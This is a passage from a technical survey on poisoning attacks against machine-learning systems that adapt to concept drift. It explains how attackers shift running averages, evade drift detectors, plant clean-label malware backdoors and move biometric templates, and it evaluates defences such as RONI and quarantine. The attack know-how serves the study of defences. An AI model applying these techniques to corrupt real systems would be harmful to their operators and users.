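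If nothing has changed, a false concept can make the walking app adapt needlessly, which lowers its accuracy and wastes computing time. If users have moved their phones to handbags, attackers can send swings of 2.5 labelled "standing" to cancel out the honest examples and block the adaptation. They can also send swings of 3.5 labelled "standing" to move the boundary up when it should move down.

An attacker can also waste the labelling budget. Checking every label is too expensive for many systems, so a person checks only the examples that seem most informative. These are likely to include false examples that appear to come from a new concept. Even if the person recognises every false example, checking them leaves less time and money for examples of the real change.

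### A detector designed to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with connections between its layers but not within them. One layer holds an example's features, a second holds a compressed description, and in this version a third holds the label. The network learns to reconstruct typical examples from the compressed description. For a new example, the reconstruction error is

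R = √(Σ(x_i − x̃_i)² + Σ(y_k − ỹ_k)²),

where x_i are the features, y_k is 1 for the given label and 0 for the others, and the tildes mark the reconstructed values. A familiar example gives a small error. An example from a new concept should give a large one.

The detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 examples and fits a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend. It then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps forecast another. If the earlier trend does not help forecast the later one, the detector signals drift.

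Two additions are meant to keep poisoned data from corrupting the network. The first reduces how much examples with extreme errors influence each training step. The second models noise in every feature and switches off inputs that appear corrupted. Both act on data that look abnormal compared with the rest of the stream and use no information about where the data came from, so the argument about indistinguishable streams applies to this detector as much as to DDM.

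### What the experiments found

The tests used 12 streams of between one million and 9.6 million examples. Six were artificial, and the other six included readings from sensors in the Intel Lab and traffic from attacks on IoT devices. For instance-based attacks, the researchers picked between 5% and 25% of the examples at random and gave each a randomly chosen wrong label. For concept-based attacks, they injected between 10 and 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. They compared their detector with five existing ones, using the same kind of decision tree as the classifier each time.

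They introduced a measure, Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR), to summarise the results. If M₀ is performance on the clean stream and M_l is performance at poisoning level l, then

RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀.

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% gives a loss of one third. The overall score is

RLR = (Σ ω_l RLR_l) / k,

where k is the number of poisoning levels and the weights ω_l add up to 1.

The published scores cannot have come from these formulas. Lower scores are better under the formulas, but the paper ranks higher scores as better. The overall formula also averages twice, first with the weights and then by dividing by k. With five levels, it could not give more than 0.2 even if poisoning reduced performance to zero every time, yet the published scores go up to 0.95. They may be the share of clean performance that remained, but the paper does not define them that way. It is safer to use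 them only to compare detectors.

WSTD, which applies a statistical test to older and newer results, ranked highest of the five existing detectors when scores were averaged over the 12 streams.

| Attack | Labels available | New detector, all streams | WSTD, all streams | New detector, Intel Lab | WSTD, Intel Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | All | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Concept-based | All | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
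| Instance-based | 5–30% | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Concept-based | 5–30% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The new detector scored highest on every stream in all four settings, and its lead was larger for false concepts than for single false labels. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, the existing detectors ended up worse than random guessing under the heaviest concept-based attacks. Yet those attacks, with 100 concepts of 250 examples each, made up at most 2.5% of any stream.

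They also removed the two additions, separately and together, to measure what each contributed. For instance-based attacks, the average score was 0.58 with neither addition, 0.71 with only the limit on extreme examples, about 0.65 with only the noise model and 0.76 with both. For concept-based attacks, the scores in the same order were 0.35, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.70. The plain network did no better than WSTD in these comparisons, so most of the advantage seems to come from the additions.

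### What the simulated attacks leave out

The instance-based attack is hard to distinguish from noise. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that the two differ, but they chose both the examples and the wrong labels at random, as one would to simulate careless labelling. Flipping only the labels near the decision boundary, all in the same direction, would be a harder test.

The false concepts were coherent, but nobody designed them to defeat this detector or to move the classifier in a chosen direction. Each was also short, lasting 250 examples, or three to ten of the detector's batches, in streams of millions of examples. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that attacks will usually come in bursts and make up a small part of the data, whereas real drift will become increasingly established. That is reasonable for an attacker with few resources. A patient attacker could keep a false concept going, and the experiments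 do not show what would happen then.

The researchers judged the detectors mainly by the accuracy of the classifier that used them, and did not report how many real changes each detector caught or how many attacks it mistook for real changes. A detector could score well by reacting less to everything, provided the real changes were mild or the decision tree could adapt to them without the detector. The experiments support the fairly modest claim that the new detector is less sensitive to random false labels and brief false concepts. They do not test the hard case, in which an attack and a real change produce the same data.

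### Drift caused by evasion

"Adversarial drift" has another meaning in some papers. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, use it for changes in the data stream caused by evasion. An attacker sends test inputs to a trained classifier, learns which ones get through and then changes the stream by sending more like them.

Adapting a model can correct drift caused by evasion. If many people start shaking their phones for step-count rewards, for example, the operator can improve the walking app by obtaining correct labels for those recordings and retraining. Poisoning, however, does its damage through adaptation, so an operator who confuses it with evasion could make things worse.

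Sethi and Kantardzic list three signs of drift caused by evasion. Only the malicious examples change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it always makes that classifier perform worse. Ordinary drift is unlikely to follow a particular model's weaknesses, so their detection system uses several models together to look for these signs. They report that it needed correct labels for less than 6% of the data on average and found drift that conventional methods with few labels missed.

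They also note that this approach fails if attackers learn enough about the training data to copy legitimate examples perfectly. No classifier using the same features can then tell the copies from legitimate examples, so the operator has to collect different information. This is the indistinguishability problem applied to single inputs instead of changes in a stream.

### Attacks on drift detectors themselves

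An attacker may also want a change to go unnoticed. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out which changes escape detectors that compare two windows. Suppose a detector compares two neighbouring windows of length l at every moment, and the stream alternates between two distributions in a cycle of length l. Each window covers one full cycle, so both contain the same mixture and the detector finds no difference.

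In tests on streams of 1,000 examples, Hinder and colleagues built such a cycle for a detector with windows of 100 examples. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, where a value near zero signals drift. In the middle 80% of runs, it was between 0.27 and 0.39, so the detector found nothing. A detector that compared new data with a fixed window of the first 150 examples gave values of 0.00 for the same kind of cycle. Running detectors with different window lengths therefore makes a change much harder to hide.

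The trick also works for a poisoner only if the cycle is present when monitoring begins. If an attacker starts sending regular bursts of false data into a clean stream, the first bursts still make the newer window different from the older one. Hinder and colleagues also let the whole distribution change, whereas an attacker with a few phones controls only part of it.

They also found a use for this blind spot. Water pressure in a pipe network varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. A detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, but with one-week windows it no longer reacted to the weekly cycle and mainly detected a leak.

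Other detectors judge each example separately. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied two of them, CADE and Transcendent, which look for programs unlike those in a malware classifier's training data. In the main experiments, a human analyst inspects the 500 programs that seem to have drifted most. The system also adds the most drifted programs to its next training set, so a poisoned program gets into that set by appearing to have drifted.

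The attack is a clean-label backdoor planted in harmless programs. To succeed, malware containing the trigger must fool the retrained classifier and stay out of the 500 samples that the analyst inspects. Yang and colleagues found that more poison could make the malware less likely to do both. In one test on Windows programs, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 increased the share of malware that fooled the classifier from 87.1% to 91.3%. But it also roughly doubled the average distance in CADE between malware with the trigger and the centre of the harmless class, from 1.15 to 2.33, which made the malware look more like drift.

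CADE compresses each program into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct it from them. It pushes the poisoned programs outwards because it must keep them distinct from one another and there is little room near the centre of the harmless class. In a larger version of CADE, which had more room, the distance from the centre fell slightly, from 0.631 to 0.592. The experiments assumed that every program added during retraining came from the attacker, which is unlikely in practice.

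Attackers can also choose when the change happens, so a defence that waits until it has measured drift always responds late, as *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out about network attacks. The malware system reduces this problem by having an analyst check suspicious programs before they do harm. This would be difficult to copy in a walking app, because few people could look at 500 short accelerometer recordings and say which ones were really walks.

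## How a learner's memory sets the cost of an attack

When nobody can check new data by hand, a system needs an automatic rule for deciding which data to learn from. One simple rule accepts only readings close to the average of earlier ones. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how many false readings an attacker needs to defeat this rule. The number depends heavily on how the system forgets old data, which it needs to do in order to adapt.

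### The cost of moving an average

Suppose a monitor in a server room measures the power draw once a minute. It keeps a running average c and treats a reading x as normal if x lies within a radius r of c. Any other reading sets off an alarm and is left out of the average. The average starts at 5 kW, and the radius is 1 kW. An employee wants to run unauthorised machines that would bring the total to 9 kW. Switching them all on at once would set off the alarm, so the employee first has to raise the average to 8 kW, a shift of three radii.

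If the monitor has a fixed memory of n readings, it updates the average by the rule

c ← c + (x − c)/n.

The most damaging reading the learner still accepts lies at the edge, x = c + r, and moves the average by r/n. The edge moves up with the average, so the next reading can be slightly higher. After i such readings the average has shifted by i/n radii, so a shift of D radii takes nD readings. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is 3,000 readings, or just over two days.

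A monitor that keeps everything starts with n readings and gives the k-th new one a weight of 1/(n + k). Each reading at the edge therefore moves the average less than the one before, and the total shift in radii is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i gives at least n(e^D − 1) readings. For the same n and D, that is about 19,000 readings, or 13 days. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later added the result for a fixed memory.

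The same arithmetic applies to a real change. If the company gradually installs new servers, the monitor with a fixed memory can follow an increase of three radii in 3,000 readings, while the other needs at least 19,000. After a year of readings, when n is 525,600, the second monitor has almost stopped learning. This makes it hard to mislead, but it would also need another 19 years to follow the same shift.

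How a fixed memory discards old data also matters. The update rule above slightly reduces the weight of every old reading each time, and replacing a randomly chosen old reading has the same effect on average. Many systems drop the oldest reading instead. Kloft and Laskov treat this as essentially equivalent, and the number of false readings an attack needs is still proportional to n, but the attacker needs fewer of them. The system drops the honest readings that hold the average back one by one, and after 1,000 false readings none remain. By then the average has moved by e − 1, or about 1.7 radii, instead of one. It reaches three radii after roughly 1,670 false readings.

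Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point most similar to the new one, which keeps the remaining data varied. In simulations with 100 initial points, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of false points, and grew faster when each point had more features.

These are worst-case figures for an attacker who knows the algorithm, the current average and all the training data, supplies every new reading and can hit the edge exactly. Kloft and Laskov defend the assumption about knowledge by pointing out that anyone who can watch the same network traffic can compute nearly the same average. The employee could estimate the average in much the same way with a power meter, but would struggle to keep the total exactly at the edge while other machines switched on and off.

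### When honest data keep arriving

An attacker who supplies only a share ν of the new readings, as in crowdsensing, faces a limit that patience cannot overcome. In a fixed memory, each false reading at the edge pushes the average out by r/n. If the honest readings are still centred where they were, each of them pulls it back by Dr/n on average. The two effects balance when

ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν).

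An attacker who controls 5% of the readings can therefore shift the average by only about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. Shifting it by three radii requires at least 75% of the readings. The size of the memory affects how quickly the average reaches the balance point, but not where that point is. A learner that keeps every reading reaches the same point more slowly.

This derivation assumes that the system always accepts honest readings. Once the average has moved far enough, however, some of them fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back, so the attacker's share of the accepted readings grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the system rejects more than a share α of honest readings, it restores an earlier, safe model and stops updating. The expected shift is then at most

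(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 without rejections. However, a real change in the environment also makes the system reject honest readings, so the safeguard would stop updates just when the system needed them.

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 ordinary web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. They had made the exploits resemble ordinary requests so closely that a shift of 0.06 to 0.18 radii would get them accepted. By the formula, an attacker needs to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to cause that shift. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

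Kloft and Laskov expect such shares to be very hard for an attacker to supply on a busy website, but a few phones could supply them in a small crowdsensing project. A longer memory would not help much either, because e^D − 1 is close to D when D is small. With n = 1,000, an attacker who supplies every new reading needs 180 readings to cause a shift of 0.18 radii against a fixed memory, and about 197 against a system that keeps everything.

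### The boiling-frog attack

A patient attacker can keep every false reading well inside the edge. If each one lies a fraction f of a radius from the current average, shifting the average by D radii takes nD/f readings when the memory is fixed. With f = 0.1, the employee needs 30,000 readings, or about three weeks, and no reading is more than 0.1 kW above the current average. This method is impractical against a monitor that keeps every reading, because it would need n(e^(D/f) − 1) readings, or about 10 million billion here.

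Researchers call this slow approach a boiling-frog attack, after the fable of a frog that stays in a pan because the water heats so gradually. In the classic experiments, Huang and colleagues attacked the network monitor described earlier by adding slightly more junk traffic each week. That monitor learned the main patterns in traffic instead of a single average, so the formulas above do not apply exactly, but the mechanism is similar. Each retraining made the previous week's junk part of normal traffic, so a little more junk no longer stood out.

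Biometric systems can be vulnerable to the same process. Some update their template, the stored description of a user's face, voice or gait, to keep recognising the user as these features change. In a template-update attack, an impostor supplies samples that the system accepts as the user's and that gradually move the template towards the impostor's own features.

Suppose a watch unlocks when it recognises its owner's gait, using a template that averages accepted walks with a fixed memory of 20. A flatmate's gait is 1.6 radii from the owner's, so the template has to move 0.6 radii before the watch accepts it. If only the flatmate wears the watch, 12 walks at the edge of what it accepts are enough. If the owner keeps wearing it too, the flatmate has to supply more than 37.5% of the walks. Once the template has moved that far, the owner's usual gait is still within the radius, so the watch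 unlocks for both of them and the owner may never notice. The flatmate's main difficulty is walking partly like the owner, especially without knowing where the edge is.

### Why the order of the data matters

The running average is a simple case of online learning. A fixed memory corresponds to a constant step size of 1/n, and keeping every example corresponds to a step size that falls as 1/t, where t is the number of examples so far. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied both kinds of step size in linear classifiers.

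Their attacker may change up to K of the T examples in a stream, but every feature has to stay between −1 and 1. If w_t is the classifier at time t and f(w_t) its error, the attacker maximises one of two quantities:

f(w_T) or f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T).

Maximising f(w_T) makes sense against a model that people use only after training, but maximising the sum is better against one they use while it learns, such as the walking app.

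In ordinary batch training, shuffling the examples does not change which model fits them best. In online learning, each example changes the starting point for the next step. The effect of example x_i on the final classifier is therefore a product,

∂w_T/∂x_i = (∂w_T/∂w_(T−1)) ⋯ (∂w_(i+2)/∂w_(i+1)) · (∂w_(i+1)/∂x_i).

The last factor is the example's immediate effect, and the others determine how much of it remains after each later step. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner has a penalty of strength 0.4 that pulls its parameters towards zero. With a constant step size of 0.1, for example, this penalty alone shrinks the effect by 4% at every step, so less than 2% of it is left after 100 steps.

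The attacker uses these products to calculate damaging changes, and must also choose where in the stream to make them. One of the three attacks repeatedly alters whichever example has the largest effect. Another tries every run of K consecutive examples. The third changes a block at the start and then single examples at regular intervals, to keep the model from recovering.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on synthetic data, handwritten digits, pictures of shoes and spam. The attacks were highly effective on all but the synthetic data. The best of them did more damage than flipping labels or inserting false examples, made with Biggio and colleagues' method, at random positions. When the learner's step size was constant or fell as 1/√t, the attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream, where few later examples could undo the damage. When the step size fell roughly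 as 1/t, they concentrated on the start.

The learner whose step fell fastest was the easiest to attack, whereas for averages a step of 1/t made attacks harder. The results differ because the attacks begin at different times. Kloft and Laskov's average starts from n clean readings, so every new step is small. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can change the first examples, when the steps are still large. The later, smaller steps are slow to repair that damage, so a long memory protects a system only if the early data are clean.

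Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent classifiers so that no small group of examples dominates, but they did not test this. Their attacker also knows the whole stream in advance, which nobody attacking a live system would. The closest earlier work they cite is by Burkard and Lagesse, who also co-wrote the 2016 proposal. In 2017 the pair poisoned a stream so that the final classifier would misclassify one chosen input.

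### Poisoning one task in a sequence

Neural networks often learn from a stream in larger batches, or tasks. In this setting, called continual learning, a network trains on one task at a time, usually without access to data from earlier ones. New training tends to overwrite what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some methods limit this by penalising changes to the network. Others store a few old examples and mix them into each new task.

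*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage an attacker can do by poisoning a single task. The attacker has no access to the model or the other tasks, so cannot calculate the best attack. Instead, the attacker corrupts the task's images, for example by blurring them, and leaves the labels correct. If the attacker corrupts only half of the task's classes, the network learns to tell classes apart by the corruption instead of by what the images show.

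In one experiment, the researchers divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes and poisoned the third task. The table gives final percentage accuracy on clean test images. The task-by-task rows are for Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method that penalises changes and stores no old examples.

| Training | Third task | Classes in tasks 1–2 | Classes in task 3 | Classes in tasks 4–5 |
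|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | Clean | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| All tasks together | One class blurred | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
| Task by task | Clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| Task by task | Both classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| Task by task | One class blurred | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |

The blur harmed only the poisoned task when the network trained on all tasks together. When it trained on one task at a time, blurring one class also lowered accuracy on earlier classes by 18.5 points and on later classes by 13.7 points. During the third task, the training data includes no clean images of earlier classes that could correct the network.

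Making LwF's penalty ten times as strong more than doubled the relative loss on earlier tasks and cut the loss on later tasks by about two fifths. Storing 2,000 old examples worked better, and accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed. But the attacker in this setting can poison only one task, so the stored examples from earlier tasks are guaranteed to be clean. Pawlak and colleagues themselves call that guarantee unrealistic.

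"Devastating" is too strong for some of the results. With another method, EWC, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18.2% even without an attack, and blurring both classes barely changed it. The attacker must also control nearly all the data in the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, corrupting 80% of the images in half of a task's classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them. A single supplier of a small batch might have that much control, but one contributor among thousands would not.

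Accuracy on held-out data from the new task does not reliably expose the attack, because those images are corrupted too. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the network before each task, testing for poison afterwards and restoring the saved network if the test is positive. The test measures how much training changed each layer's average response to the task's images. The threshold comes from a clean task early in the sequence.

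The threshold was set at the largest value from repeated training on that clean task. The test then caught 80% of the poisoned tasks when the attacker had corrupted every class and 60% when the attacker had corrupted half. In the second case, it also rejected 2.2% of clean tasks. Pawlak and colleagues say that 92% of the tasks in their test set were clean, but the overall accuracies they report fit a set in which only about 69% were. If 8% of tasks really were poisoned, the test would raise about two false alarms for every five attacks it caught in the second case.

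The more serious problem is that a camera with a dirty lens also produces blurred images with correct labels. A system that has to keep working with that camera needs to learn from these images, but this defence could discard them as poison.

### Frequent and infrequent attacks

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) considers an attacker who can poison several tasks. The learner minimises the error on the current task plus a penalty for moving away from the previous model. The paper classifies attacks by how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each change may be, and whether the changes are "shifted", meaning they push in some direction on average. A frequent attack poisons a fixed proportion of tasks, while an infrequent one poisons a fixed number however long learning continues. A change is "unbounded" if its permitted size, measured as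 a mean square, grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

| Frequency | Size of each change | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the model converges |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee that the model converges |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Converges with their detection method |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Converges, and faster with their defence |

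The proof for frequent, shifted attacks returns to the running average. With a single parameter, the learner's update is

w_t = c_t w_(t−1) + (1 − c_t)(y_t + η_t),

where y_t is the honest data, η_t is the attacker's change and c_t, between 0 and 1, is how much of the old estimate the learner keeps. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ in every task. If m_t is the expected error after task t, then

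m_T − Δ = c_1 c_2 ⋯ c_T (m_0 − Δ).

Every choice of c_t leaves the learner with at least one of two errors. If it forgets enough for the product to shrink to zero, its initial error disappears but it ends up wrong by Δ. If it forgets less, some of the initial error never goes away.

This result has limits. Failing to converge means that some error always remains, but the error is small if Δ is small. The attacker in the proof also poisons every task, so the data look exactly like those from an honest environment in which the true value is higher by Δ. An attacker who poisons one task in ten leaves nine honest ones for comparison. The proof covers only learners that use a penalty to retain past learning, so it does not rule out a method that stores results from many tasks and compares them.

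For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification. It takes the two latest changes to the model, removes the part that depends on older history, and compares what remains to calculate a score. If the score is unusually high, the system discards both changes, because it cannot tell which task was poisoned. With K poisoned tasks out of T, the remaining error is proportional to K²/T. Ten poisoned tasks therefore leave a tenth as much error after 1,000 tasks as after 100.

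The guarantee applies to linear models when the attacker changes only labels and the correct parameters are the same in every task. The learner's penalty grows with all the data it has seen, so the learner behaves like the average that keeps all past data. This long memory does no harm in a stable environment. If the correct parameters changed over time, this memory would slow adaptation, and the proof does not cover that case.

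Hu and Duan tested the method by poisoning ten of 100 tasks made from CIFAR-10 and ten of 100 made from CIFAR-100, and it detected every attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. The CIFAR-100 attack was conspicuous, however, because it added 10 to each of the 768 features. In the experiments, the system raised an alarm when a score was well above the average of recent scores, for example 2.5 times the average of the previous five. A boiling-frog attacker would make small changes in many tasks, which would raise the recent average along with the score. Hu and Duan also offer no guarantee for frequent, shifted attacks like this one.

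Their other defence is for frequent, bounded attacks without a shift. It adjusts the penalty so that the model reacts less to the features an attacker would exploit most. When the attacker could poison every CIFAR-100 task, this defence kept accuracy higher than EWC or iCaRL, a method that stores old examples. iCaRL had performed better than EWC when only ten tasks were poisoned, but did much worse under the frequent attack. Hu and Duan think this is because it has no penalty. Some of its stored examples were presumably poisoned too. The defence assumes that the attacker's changes average out to zero, so it can help against an attacker who wants to slow learning down, but isn't guaranteed to work against one who steadily steers the model in a chosen direction.

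## Screening new data against trusted data

An operator can screen new data by comparing them with a trusted set, which the operator has good reason to believe is correct and which incoming data cannot alter. A running average is a poor standard for this comparison because earlier false readings may already have shifted it. Screening against a trusted set is one form of data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious data before training.

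### Removing outliers

The simplest kind of sanitisation removes outliers, examples that look unlike the rest. The operator scores each example by how unusual it is, discards the highest-scoring examples in each category and trains on what remains. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, each set to discard 5% of every category.

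| Filter | What raises an example's score |
|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the average of all examples with the same label |
| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line that joins the averages of the two categories |
| Loss | A large error on the example by a model trained on all the data |
| SVD | Features that do not fit the main patterns in the data |
| k-NN | Distance to the fifth-nearest example |

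Screening relies on the idea that a false example has to differ from honest ones to do much damage, so the damaging ones should stand out. In the toy walking app, data from someone who shakes a phone hard and labels the result "standing" would stand out. But unusual examples are often honest, and *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that outlier filters can pick out harmless ones. A filter that always discards 5% of examples also removes honest data when nobody is attacking. In a walking app, data from people who limp or use a stick would probably be among the first removed.

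Koh and colleagues' filters calculated their averages, patterns and distances from the data under inspection, including any false examples. An operator with a trusted dataset can use that instead.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures what an example does to the model, however ordinary or odd it looks. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced it for SpamBayes. To decide whether the filter should learn from a new message Q, the method works as follows:

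1. Draw a small training set T and a separate test set V from trusted mail.
2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. Count the messages in V that each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with new draws of T and V, and average the differences.
5. Reject Q if it lowers the count by more than a threshold.

If a(T, V) is the number of messages in V that a filter trained on T gets right, the average over k draws is

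Δ(Q) = (1/k) Σ [a(T_i ∪ {Q}, V_i) − a(T_i, V_i)],

and the operator rejects Q when Δ(Q) < −τ, where τ is the threshold. T has to be small for this to work, since one message among 20 can change a filter visibly and one among 10,000 usually cannot.

In the first test, T held 20 messages, V held 50 and k was five. Nelson and colleagues tried 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised, out of about 25, by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures would have caught every attack without a false alarm.

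The researchers chose their threshold after seeing both honest and attack messages, but an operator usually has no attack messages. The same researchers later calculated the threshold from trusted mail alone. They set aside 50 trusted messages, measured the effect of each one in the same way, and placed the threshold three standard deviations below the median effect. If the effects followed a normal distribution, this would reject well under 1% of honest messages. It rejected about 3%, which is a good reason to measure a filter's false alarm rate instead of calculating it from theory.

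RONI still caught every dictionary attack in this larger test. Without RONI, one version of the attack, making up 1% of the training mail, cut the share of legitimate messages that the filter recognised to 47%. With RONI, the share was 95%, compared with 97% with no attack and no defence. Even without an attack, the share of spam recognised rose from 80% to 87% with RONI, perhaps because it rejected some non-attack messages that made the filter less accurate.

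RONI did much worse against attacks that targeted a single expected email. Even when the attacker had guessed every word of that email, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages, and the filter still sent 66% of the target emails to spam. The test set V contained no emails much like the target, so most of the damage did not show up there. For the same reason, RONI would miss the earlier attack on people who walk with a gentle swing if the trusted set included no one who walks that way.

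*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted version, tRONI, which measures each example's effect on the target alone. The operator must therefore know what the attacker is targeting. This may be practical for a few obviously important inputs, such as one patient's daily walk, but not for every possible target.

RONI is also slow, because it trains extra models for every candidate. In the larger spam test, it increased training time about a hundredfold. The delay hardly matters for an app that only updates two averages, but a phone could not retrain a large neural network several times for each new recording.

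### The argument against static filters

Lagesse and colleagues argued in 2016 that RONI "does not fit well in dynamic environments". They extended the criticism to other defences that passively accept whatever data arrive and then decide how to use them. The argument has three steps:

1. These filters reject data that differ from past data.
2. In a changing environment, valid data come to differ from past data.
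3. So the filters reject valid data and prevent the system from adapting.

The first premise is true of an outlier filter fitted to an old trusted set. It is less accurate for a filter that recalculates its averages from incoming data, since enough new examples will shift what counts as normal. It is wrong as stated for RONI, which rejects examples that lower accuracy on the trusted set, because an unfamiliar example need not do that. If the walking app starts to receive recordings of running, with swings far above anything in the trusted set, learning to label them "running" may not reduce its accuracy on the old recordings. RONI is more likely to reject new examples that contradict old ones, as when a swing that used to indicate standing now indicates walking.

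Few people would dispute the second premise, which is close to the definition of concept drift. How much and how fast the data change still matters, because a small change may stay within the threshold.

A filter that uses an outdated trusted set can reject honest data that conflict with it. RONI's developers had similarly warned that their method might reject a new kind of spam because it was unlike earlier spam and closer to some legitimate mail, though they found the effect hard to quantify. Lagesse and colleagues did not measure it either.

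### An invented example: walking after an injury

Suppose the toy walking app has learned from one user's data, with 100 standing examples whose swings average 1 and 100 walking examples whose swings average 5. Its boundary is at 3. The trusted set contains another 100 recordings of each activity, and the app classifies all 200 correctly. Most are far from the boundary, but four standing recordings in which the user was fidgeting have swings between 2.8 and 3, and five slow walks have swings between 3 and 3.4. The operator tests new data in batches of 20 and rejects any batch that lowers accuracy on the trusted set by more than one percentage point, which is two recordings.

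The user then injures a knee, and every walk now records a swing of 2.5. A batch of 20 such walks, correctly labelled, would lower the walking average to 4.58 and the boundary to 2.79. The app would then misclassify the four fidgeting recordings as walking, and accuracy on the trusted set would fall by two points. The operator therefore rejects the batch, and rejects every later batch for the same reason.

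Meanwhile, malware on the phone replays old walks from before the injury. In each batch of 20, it labels 15 correctly and five as "standing". The first batch moves the boundary to 3.10 and causes an error on one of the slow walks, which lowers accuracy by only half a point, so the batch passes. If the slow walks are evenly spread, the next four batches each lower accuracy by another half a point. By then the boundary is at 3.4 and accuracy has fallen by 2.5 points, more than the honest batch would have lowered it. As the knee heals and the user's swing increases, the app will keep recording walks as standing until the swing passes 3.4.

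The result depends on the batch size. If the operator tested the injured walks five at a time, four batches would bring the boundary down to the same 2.79, but each might cause only one more recording to be misclassified, so all four would pass. RONI therefore does not necessarily block a change that arrives in small batches, and Lagesse and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for gradual drift. An attacker can choose how much false data to put in each batch, which is an advantage over the injured user, who cannot choose how to walk.

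The operator could also compare every new model with the original instead of the latest. That would stop the attack at the third batch, with the boundary at 3.18, but it would also permanently limit how far the app could adapt to a legitimate change.

### Refreshing, quarantining and keeping a second model

To refresh the trusted set, a physiotherapist could watch the injured user walk and confirm 50 new recordings to replace 50 of the old brisk walks. But the batch of 20 would still fail the test. With the boundary at 2.79, the app still misclassifies walks at 2.5, so the batch fixes no errors on the new trusted recordings and causes four on the old ones. The app needs at least 67 injured walks before the boundary falls below 2.5. A batch of 80 would move it to 2.44, classify all 50 new recordings correctly and raise accuracy by 23 points. Real walks vary more than these, so smaller batches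 would probably show some benefit. Even so, a filter that tests data in small pieces can miss an improvement that appears only when the pieces are combined.

Refreshing the trusted set takes time from someone who can check the labels, and every refresh is another chance for false data to get in. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned training data, cites tests of five defences that compare new data with a trusted set. Their performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, which would be a single recording in a set of 200. RONI may be less fragile, because one wrong label in 200 changes its accuracy count by only half a percentage point. But a system that automatically refreshed its trusted set with data that had recently passed the filter would again be open to the boiling-frog attack.

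Quarantine means holding back suspicious data instead of deleting it. The app could keep the rejected walks until it had 80 and then test them together. This would work once the trusted set was up to date. In the meantime, the app would be poorly adapted to the user, and the operator would have to store personal data for longer.

Someone also has to decide which quarantined data to release. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes an email system that quarantined suspected viruses for an administrator to review. Accelerometer recordings are much harder to review, but the app could ask the user what they were doing at the time, unless the malware can answer for them. An attacker could also waste the reviewer's time, as they could waste the labelling budget.

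Alternatively, the operator could keep the old model running the app while a second model learns from the rejected data, then switch if the new model proves better. This avoids a hasty decision but takes extra memory and computing power, which small devices may not have. Disagreement between the models shows that something has changed, but not which one is right. A second model of a different type may be harder to fool in the same way. Yang and colleagues found that attacks designed for a malware classifier worked differently on the drift detectors that accompanied it.

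Several models can be combined by giving more weight to those that have made fewer errors. Some methods for doing this guarantee that, over time, the average error will be close to that of the best single model, even if an attacker chooses the data. But errors are measured against the labels the system receives, so if the attacker supplies those labels, the model with the fewest measured errors may be one that has learned the false labels. The operator therefore still needs some trustworthy labels from after the change, whichever reply they choose.

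### Attackers who know the filter

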